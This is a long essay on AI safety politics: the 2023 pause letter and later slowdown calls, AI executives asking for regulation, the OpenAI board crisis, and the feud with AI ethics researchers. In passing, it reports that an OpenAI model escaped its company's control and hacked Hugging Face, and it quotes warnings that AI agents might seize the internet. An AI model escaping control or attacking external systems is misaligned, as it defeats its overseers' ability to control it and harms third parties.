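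A forum reader objected that this was like walking through thick fog towards a cliff and planning to stop at the edge, because the tests might miss something and getting every country and company to agree on a halt could take years. David Manheim, who favoured a pause and a regulator, similarly argued that because treaties take so long, negotiations should begin at once, with a pause to follow in about two years.

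Belrose opposed any pause. She gave three reasons:

1. Safety research depends on trial and error with current models. Before 2020 researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on, and in her view most of their theories from that period had turned out badly. A pause would leave them studying GPT-4 while the problems of later models went unexamined.
2. Chips would go on improving during a pause. When it ended, developers could use several years of better hardware at once, and AI might leap ahead too suddenly for anyone to correct mistakes. People in the field call this stored-up capacity a compute overhang.
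3. Work would move to countries without a pause, or to secret projects, and the people who moved would be the least cautious.

Her second argument is much weaker against the letter than against a long ban. She estimated that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause (2⁴), which would be a large jump, but only about 15 per cent more after six months (2^0.2). Companies could also save up money and ideas during a pause, so the true jump would be somewhat larger, but six months was too short to do much harm of this kind, or much good.

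The third argument applied more directly to the letter, because the companies most likely to honour a voluntary pause were those most worried about safety. Manheim answered that imperfect agreements can still work, and cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Belrose thought that most such treaties fail and that enforcing a successful one would require a dangerous amount of global power.

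Several forum readers objected that the participants were debating only whether a pause would be good. A campaign for a pause, they argued, might be worth running even if the pause never came, because it shows that the people who warn of catastrophe mean it. This is the best defence of the letter, and it can be made without defending a six-month pause.

### Later calls to slow down

In October 2025 the institute tried again with a short statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. It called for a ban on developing such AI until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories included Hinton, who had not signed in 2023, and Bannon, who would have been an unlikely signatory then. The institute met one of the main objections to the 2023 letter by replacing the deadline with conditions,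 but its proposal still had no method of enforcement.

The AI companies took up the subject in 2026. In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors. By then, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own software, Fortune (2026) reported. *When AI builds itself* argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development, or temporarily halt it, if needed. It proposed a global agreement on how to do so and a way to check that competitors complied, according to To Vima. It also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. Two years earlier, Clark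 had included worldwide halts among the policies he opposed.

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) lists the OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Amodei, Clark and Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI, among the signatories. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its DeepMind division. Musk's company was conspicuously absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

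Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that the industry had to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. In January he had still argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report, gives his main proposals: outside evaluators would work inside every company, and democratic governments would agree on safety standards. A full slowdown would probably need authoritarian states as well. He warned that large groups of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Altman also supported a voluntary slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace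 of AI development* (2026) reported.

| Request | Addressed to | What should happen | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI labs, with governments as the fallback | Immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody by name | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Once scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
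| Favaro and Clark, June 2026 | Leading developers and governments | Create a verifiable way to slow or pause | No pause requested yet |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | The US government | Support work on the tools for pacing automated AI development | No slowdown requested yet |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI companies, then governments | Slow the growth of AI's abilities now, with evaluators inside the companies | No date given |

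Amodei's call is the closest to the 2023 letter because it asks the companies to act at once. But he wanted slower progress rather than the stop the institute had wanted, and he said more about who would do the checking. The June and July requests are closer to what the anonymous researcher had wanted in 2023, which was to prepare first and stop when the evidence justified it. By July there was some evidence, because an OpenAI model had escaped the company's control and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

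The later calls therefore support the signatories' view that competing companies might need to slow down and that none could do so alone, but they do not show that March 2023 was the right time to start. One supporter of the July letter said that pausing for a year at GPT-2 would have changed nothing, whereas six extra months in 2026 might determine the outcome, because AI agents had made the best safety researchers much faster.

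The strongest evidence against the drafters is that the tools for a pause were still missing in July 2026, when the employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of AI. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded companies in several countries to agree, as Favaro and Clark acknowledged, and the Council on Foreign Relations called their plan "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". The 2023 letter had asked for some of the necessary tools, such as the tracking of computing power and independent audits, but its drafters wanted the pause to start at once, before those tools were in place. They could have led with the tools instead, which would have avoided an arbitrary deadline that could look foolish by September 2023. Such a letter would probably have received less attention, because an appeal for better auditing does not make front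 pages around the world.

More careful wording might not have spared moderates the label either. The July letter used the word "pacing" and did not call for changing the speed of development, but Mowshowitz noted that many opponents ignored the distinction. Favaro and Clark had asked only for the option to pause, but Fortune reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause.

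## Relying on AI company leaders who asked for regulation

Almost nobody at the leading AI companies signed the pause letter. Within about ten weeks, the heads of three of those companies had publicly ranked AI with nuclear war, and one had asked the Senate to require companies like his to apply for a licence. Company leaders became the people advocates quoted most often in support of their case. Critics have since said that these leaders were insincere, that they were unreliable allies, and that relying on them made AI safety look like corporate self-interest. Each of these criticisms needs its own evidence, though people often treat them as one.

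### From the Senate to the White House

Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, beside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. Senator John Kennedy asked all three what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. According to the *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman wanted a new agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of developers who broke the rules. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent experts to audit the results.

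The senators responded warmly. Dick Durbin could not recall large companies coming before them to "plead with us to regulate them". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had met many industries that supported regulation in general but opposed every specific rule, but he thought this willingness to be regulated was genuine. Even Marcus, who had just complained that the big companies' plan "boils down to trust us", vouched for Altman's sincerity. Montgomery was more guarded and preferred regulating risky uses of AI to regulating the technology itself.

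Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. As Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Hendrycks kept the statement to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. He said a list of 30 proposals would dilute the message.

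On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies made promises to President Biden. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) covers testing before release, partly by independent experts, protection of model weights (the trained parameters), public reports on what models can and cannot do, and ways to mark AI-generated content. The companies faced no penalties for breaking these promises, most of which applied only to models more powerful than any already released.

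Advocates had good reasons to welcome all this. Sceptics had long dismissed the fear of extinction as science fiction, and people tend to believe a chief executive who warns about his own product because he seems to be speaking against his own interest. The companies also had information that any regulator would need, and the president listened to them. The New York Times put "Industry Leaders" in its headline, although Hinton and Bengio had signed too. Not everybody mistook the promises for a solution. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called them "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding rules, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

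### Baptists and bootleggers

Economists tend to be suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out rules and shape them for their own benefit, a process known as regulatory capture. It usually works like this:

1. A rule matters enormously to a few companies and only slightly to everybody else, so those companies do most of the lobbying.
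2. The regulator needs technical knowledge that the companies have, and it hires people who used to work for them or hope to do so later.
3. Officials come to see the industry's problems as the largest companies see them, and write rules those companies can live with.
4. Newcomers can't afford to comply, so the rules protect the companies they were meant to restrain.

Suppose an AI licence costs $20 million a year in audits and lawyers. A company with $2 billion in revenue would spend 1 per cent of it on the licence, while a start-up with $10 million would have to close. The large company may think the licence is worth more than it costs.

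Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how rules of this kind win public support. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could use the Baptists' arguments to justify a ban that also benefited the bootleggers. The two groups did not need to meet, and the model works best if the Baptists are completely sincere.

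The investor Marc Andreessen applied the Baptists-and-bootleggers model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists were people who truly feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if the government protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He added that people paid to worry about AI may be a bit of both, and that the bootleggers tend to win. In October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. LeCun then accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, and told Tegmark that his campaign would leave a few companies in control of AI.

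These critics had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, Ng runs a fund that builds them, and LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving its models away. But people who were not competitors had raised the same objection at the May hearing. Marcus warned of rules so burdensome "that only the big players can do it". Senator Josh Hawley said that regulators usually end up under the control of the companies they oversee, and suggested letting people sue instead.

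Altman answered part of the objection in advance by telling the senators that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that rules should leave room for smaller companies and open-source projects. He also told Senator Cory Booker that having only a few companies at the frontier had benefits because there would be fewer to watch, though a company trying to limit competition might have made a similar argument.

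### What the companies did next

OpenAI became less enthusiastic about regulation whenever legislators came close to passing an actual rule. If Altman had wanted a licence to keep out competitors, he would probably have kept asking for one as it became more likely.

The earliest evidence came a month after the Senate hearing, when TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). Much of the lobbying took place in 2022, before Altman testified. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*, the company repeatedly told officials not to class its general-purpose systems as "high risk", a label that brings strict duties. Some of OpenAI's proposed amendments appeared in the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023.

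Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for far more powerful future systems and did not think existing models needed it. These positions are less contradictory than they look, because a person can believe both that GPT-3 was harmless and that its successors might not be. The belief was still convenient for his company, because the strict rules would always apply to a product it had not yet started selling.

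OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful models, although he had proposed a licence that would have required this two years earlier. He now wanted a single light federal framework instead of different rules in every state.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the fundraising network that opposes most state regulation of AI. Andreessen's firm was its other main backer, so the investor who had accused AI executives of wanting a government-protected cartel was now funding the same campaign as one of them. The network's first target in the 2026 elections was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state bill on AI safety and was running for Congress. Anthropic, by contrast, gave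 $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

If OpenAI had planned to use licensing to keep out competitors, it would hardly have fought so many of the rules that would have made up such a system. A weaker version of the capture charge is still plausible, because companies sometimes call for a distant federal law to head off a stricter, more immediate one. Altman's 2025 request for a single light framework would fit that pattern. It would also fit a man who follows the political mood, and when the mood changed in September 2026, he came out for a voluntary slowdown. By then there was also better evidence of danger, so that change at least may have been an honest response to events.

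Companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that eventually signed against 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent overall but only 17 per cent for protecting model weights, on which 11 companies scored zero.

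A zero means the researchers found no public proof, and a company may have sensible reasons for keeping its security arrangements private. Several of the 16 also build few models of their own. The more serious problem is that the White House never set up a way to check. Outsiders often could not tell whether a company had quietly kept its promise or done nothing, or whether the promise had changed its plans.

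### The board that dismissed Altman

Altman had given the senators another reason to trust OpenAI by telling them that a non-profit governed the company and that he held no equity in it. Booker called him "a bit of a unicorn". Marcus was less reassured, and warned that other people could buy such companies "and do what they like with them". Six months later the non-profit's directors used their power to fire Altman.

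On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

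The directors would not explain why they had removed Altman, so other people offered their own explanations. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and the investor Vinod Khosla blamed the affair on the board's "religion" of effective altruism. Many commentators described the removal as a coup by people afraid of AI. Emmett Shear, who briefly served as interim chief executive, said within days that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, but few people were interested by then.

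Later accounts mostly support Shear. The dispute was about Altman's honesty, although some of the statements at issue concerned safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, which published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had removed Altman because of a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that his conduct had not made his removal necessary. In May 2024, Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. OpenAI replied that he had no financial interest in the fund. In 2025 Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist and one of the four directors, testified about a memo he had written for the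 board accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

The wider movement had no vote on OpenAI's board, so it would be unfair to blame it for the directors' failure to explain what they had done. But the episode showed that a board with a legal duty to put humanity first could not hold its chief executive to account once the staff and the main investor objected. After that, advocates had little excuse for relying on promises that only OpenAI's board could enforce.

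### Sincerity, reliability and appearances

The accusation of insincerity returned strongly in September 2026. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about human extinction that went viral, and the heads of the frontier companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Commentators again suspected a scheme to sell products, distract from present harms or shut out competitors.

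Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called all these theories "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Some people who left the companies also gave up a great deal to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's promise not to criticise it.

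His second argument is that the leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI existed and when he had no job in technology. Altman wrote a similar warning early in 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, and Blumenthal quoted it at the 2023 hearing. Alexander also thought such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and a company that wants light regulation does take a strange risk by telling legislators that its product might kill people.

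The survey shows that companies did not invent the fear, but it can't show what Altman thought. The early statements are better evidence of that. They make outright insincerity unlikely, but they don't show that the leaders were reliable. Alexander himself retells a New Yorker story about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid an arms race, but he recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

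Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, believes that the insiders mean what they say but will drop any promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient, because each has convinced himself that the fate of humanity depends on his company building advanced AI first. He goes too far when he says that people in this community do not want governments to intervene. More than a thousand company employees had asked the American government for help two months earlier, and Anthropic was funding candidates who wanted regulation. But his prediction about dropped promises fits OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 well.

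Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, directs suspicion at the advocates rather than the companies. He argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and he wants humanists to take the lead instead. He and Alexander can both be right. If Amodei was arguing strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013, that is good reason to think he means his warnings, and equally good reason to wonder whether his old friends can judge his company impartially.

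Financial ties have made the advocates' friendship with Anthropic harder to ignore. Joe Carlsmith moved to the company from Open Philanthropy, the advocates' largest funder. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he acknowledged that his shares created "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why someone whose work might lead him to judge a model unsafe should stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Anthropic went public on the day Williams published his essay. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, pointed out that the offering had created billionaires and multimillionaires who sympathise with effective altruism. Some will probably give to AI safety groups, which would then depend on fortunes that rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

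The damage this association did to the cause is harder to measure. Andreessen was calling AI executives bootleggers within weeks of Altman's testimony, and critics were still making the charge three years later. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and found dozens of accounts promoting attacks on AI safety after Coxon resigned. Some critics said that the warnings served to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, while others called the advocates a doomer cult or tied them to the "woke left". Much of the promotion came from accounts linked to the White House, Andreessen's firm and Leading the Future, a network that OpenAI's president helps to fund, even though some critics accused the cause of serving OpenAI.

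Johnston runs a group that campaigns against misconduct by AI companies, and counts of posts can't show how many readers were convinced. Still, the variety of the attacks suggests that opponents would have found other grounds for criticism if Altman had never testified before the Senate. The Trump administration also attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. An official who thinks the danger is imaginary can make that criticism without believing in a corporate plot.

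Advocates could have asked more of the executives who signed the extinction statement in 2023. Turning them away would have been a poor alternative, since their names were a large part of what made the statement news. But the brevity that let so many people sign also meant that Altman had made no commitment anyone could later hold him to. That summer, advocates could have asked for signatures on a particular bill or on promises with deadlines and outside checks. Fewer people would have signed, but the request would have shown who was willing to accept a rule at a time when refusing would have been embarrassing.

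The Center for AI Safety has since taken a harder line with Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company first sold shares to the public, the center led a statement condemning the risks Anthropic was taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Three and a half years earlier, Amodei's signature had been among the most useful in promoting the center's statement on AI risk.

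## The quarrel with AI ethics researchers over extinction risk

Some of the harshest attacks on the pause letter and the extinction statement came from AI ethics researchers, who seemed like natural allies for anyone who wanted to regulate the AI companies. They had distrusted those companies for years before the Center for AI Safety turned against Anthropic. Critics say AI safety advocates provoked the quarrel by treating harm to living people as a minor matter, and lost help they later needed.

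### A field with its own record

By 2023 AI ethics had its own conference and institutes, and a record of finding faults in products that people were already using. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Journalists had found racial bias in software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, relying partly on an algorithm.

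Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) that ever larger language models consume a great deal of energy, absorb the prejudices of the web, and produce fluent text that readers mistake for thought. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 after she refused to withdraw the paper, though Google said she had resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which, according to TIME, studies the badly paid workers behind AI products and the beliefs of the people trying to build artificial general intelligence.

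Researchers with this background attribute AI's harms to what companies and governments choose to do with it. Warnings that a future machine might kill everyone therefore seemed to them to blame the machine, excuse its makers, and draw attention away from people already suffering. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, complained of science fiction "dressed up as science". Deborah Raji, who audits AI systems, said in June 2023 that the "sci-fi narrative" distracted from problems people could start working on immediately.

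### The attacks of 2023 and 2024

The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" as support, but its drafters had evidently not consulted the paper's authors, who replied within days. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

On 31 March, all four authors replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds", which they thought advertised the products, encouraged people to trust them and moved responsibility from the builders to the software. They said the letter ignored exploited workers, stolen data and the power of a few companies, and they blamed this on longtermism, the view that protecting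 the far future is among the most important moral tasks. They wanted laws that would force developers to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for their products' output. They also wanted workers, migrants and artists to have a say.

The letter did mention disruption to the economy and democracy, though only as a future harm that AI "will cause". It also called for audits and liability. The two sides agreed more about what the law should require than about the reasons for it. Their one large difference on policy was the pause, which would not have affected systems already on sale.

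In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that such talk suited the technology companies and hindered regulation of existing harms. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly 2023) replied to the editorial, and *Big bang, low bar* later developed the same case from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That rule is a good reason to study extinction risk, but it doesn't settle whether talking about that risk crowds out other subjects.

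The claim that extinction talk suited the companies was also weakened by company leaders who made the editorial's argument themselves. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists both Gebru and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among those who called the risk a distraction. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said much the same in June 2023. A company that sells AI may well prefer whichever rules it expects to escape, whether they cover present harms or future ones.

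Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most sweeping attack in a 2024 paper. They blame the race to build artificial general intelligence on a group of overlapping movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the thinking behind this race descends from twentieth-century eugenics and retains its prejudices, and that its followers use the language of "safety" to escape accountability. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes two waves of eugenics, a first that tried to control who had children and a second that aims to improve human beings through technology. Gebru and Torres would rather have engineers build systems for defined tasks, which they can test properly, than a machine meant to do everything.

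Many safety researchers would accept the point about testing, which doesn't depend on the history. The history is a weak argument against extinction risk, because the views on heredity held by the first people to worry about AI have no bearing on whether a future AI will escape control. The acronym also groups Yudkowsky, who wants to ban such AI, with people who are racing to build it. Torres replies that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true, but they oppose each other on whether to restrain the technology now, which is the question legislators have to decide.

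### Testing the distraction charge

"Distraction" could mean several things, and each needs different evidence:

1. People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
2. Extinction stories take up space in the press that present harms would otherwise get.
3. Donors move money from present harms to extinction.
4. Legislators neglect present harms because extinction takes up their time.

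Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

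As intended, the extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised the rating of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Only the second experiment gave any support to the distraction charge. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but after a correction for the number of tests, this result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

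This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge. But the participants had lived through a year of extinction headlines before the first experiment began, so if those headlines had already changed their priorities, the control group's priorities would have changed too. The effect of reading five headlines once is also weak evidence about the effect of months of coverage. And the experiments can't show how people choose when their time or money is limited, such as a senator who considers both dangers grave but has time for only one hearing, or a foundation that takes both seriously but has one budget.

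On the second claim, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). They used GPT-4o to identify and classify the harms in each article, and found 16,312 articles that mentioned at least one harm.

| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
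| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0 per cent of the articles, nearly twice the share for existential risk. Environmental impact was the only main complaint in "Stochastic Parrots" that received less coverage than extinction. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, at 9.1 against 6.8 per cent. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use, and left-leaning ones about economic and environmental harm, according to the same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025).

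The team could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles it had identified, largely because of paywalls. A manual check also found that GPT-4o had put roughly one item in seven into a clearly wrong category. An average over nearly three years can also hide a few weeks in spring 2023 when extinction dominated coverage. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that extinction pushed everything else out of the news.

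There is less evidence that talk of extinction took money from ethics researchers. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group, the Algorithmic Justice League, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These groups might have received still more if nobody had mentioned extinction, but the grants at least rule out a sudden collapse in funding. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, still complains that money and posts go to people obsessed with doom while experienced experts sit unemployed. She partly blames President Trump's treatment of non-profits and universities, which probably hurt ethics researchers much more than any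 open letter did.

Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the largest models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, and a year later Trump signed a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The Bletchley summit is the best example of extinction risk crowding out present harms. Three of its four discussions of risk covered catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments could deal better with present harms. That was a reasonable division of labour, but it left less time for those harms at the summit.

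### Whether an alliance was on offer

Some safety advocates were dismissive of ethics researchers' concerns. When CNN asked Hinton in 2023 about Gebru's criticisms of Google, he replied that her and her colleagues' concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over (West Hawaii Today, 2023). Taken literally, the remark only compared the size of two dangers, but Hinton had stayed at Google for more than two years after Gebru lost her job over her warning. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, found the remark stunning. She told Fast Company Middle East that the earliest well-grounded warnings had generally come from women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, and that people took notice only when they heard it "from the father".

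One complaint from inside the field, made in Euan McLean's interviews, was that many in AI safety had been too quick to dismiss AI ethicists. A reader replied that he had heard ethicists were uncooperative when safety researchers approached them, then added that "maybe we are just bad at politics and coalition-building". Another reader was put off when PauseAI sought an alliance with opponents of AI-generated art.

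Some people took a friendlier approach. In August 2023 Brauner and Chan, two doctoral students who worked on safety, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing AI's present problems could also help to prevent extinction. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses defining the field as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include the study of biased software.

Some ethics researchers did not want an alliance on any terms. Gebru had attacked effective altruism's "dangerous brand of 'AI safety'" in Wired before the pause letter was published. In a July 2023 post excerpted by OODA Loop, Bender rejected the idea of a "schism" between the two fields as "ahistorical", since a schism divides a group that was once united and hers had never belonged with people who feared rogue machines. A more polite pause letter would probably not have won over someone who thought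 the whole outlook behind it came from eugenics.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in the two fields worked together. They sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword and traced co-authorship. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, whereas random pairing would give about half.

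That figure exaggerates the divide. The percentages Roytburg and Miller report for each camp add up only if the calculation leaves out every author who had worked on both subjects, and these were 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers. A single keyword was enough to count an author as "mixed", so some of them may have had little to do with the other camp. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest routes between the camps. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of that dependence comes from the way scientists collaborate in general.

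Researchers from the two fields did work together, including some who had been on opposite sides in 2023. Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, and its contributors included Hinton and Russell as well as Raji, Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Roytburg and Miller fault the report for largely neglecting bias and fairness, although it has a section on bias. They wrote their own paper for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The association tries to bring the fields together, but its call for papers still tended to put them in separate tracks. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an opinion piece, describes ethicists as moving toward safety concerns and safety advocates as taking social problems more seriously.

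Safety advocates do not appear to have lost any vote because of the quarrel. Trump revoked an executive order that both protected civil rights and required safety reports, and an endorsement from Gebru would not have stopped him. Allies on the left mattered more in California, but the actors' union supported SB 1047 anyway, and the legislature passed the bill before the governor vetoed it. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Now Institute, an ethics group, both opposed it without having settled their differences. A closer alliance might even have lost Republican votes, since many Republicans disliked work on bias at least as much as warnings about extinction.

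The advocates lost goodwill and probably some of the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained public action, whereas concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. Ethics researchers had studied several such subjects for years and could have told the advocates a good deal about them. Nobody could have won over Bender or Gebru in March 2023, but the institute could have asked them before citing their paper. Hinton could also have answered CNN's question without ranking their concerns below his own.

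## Licensing and limits on open-weight models above a compute threshold

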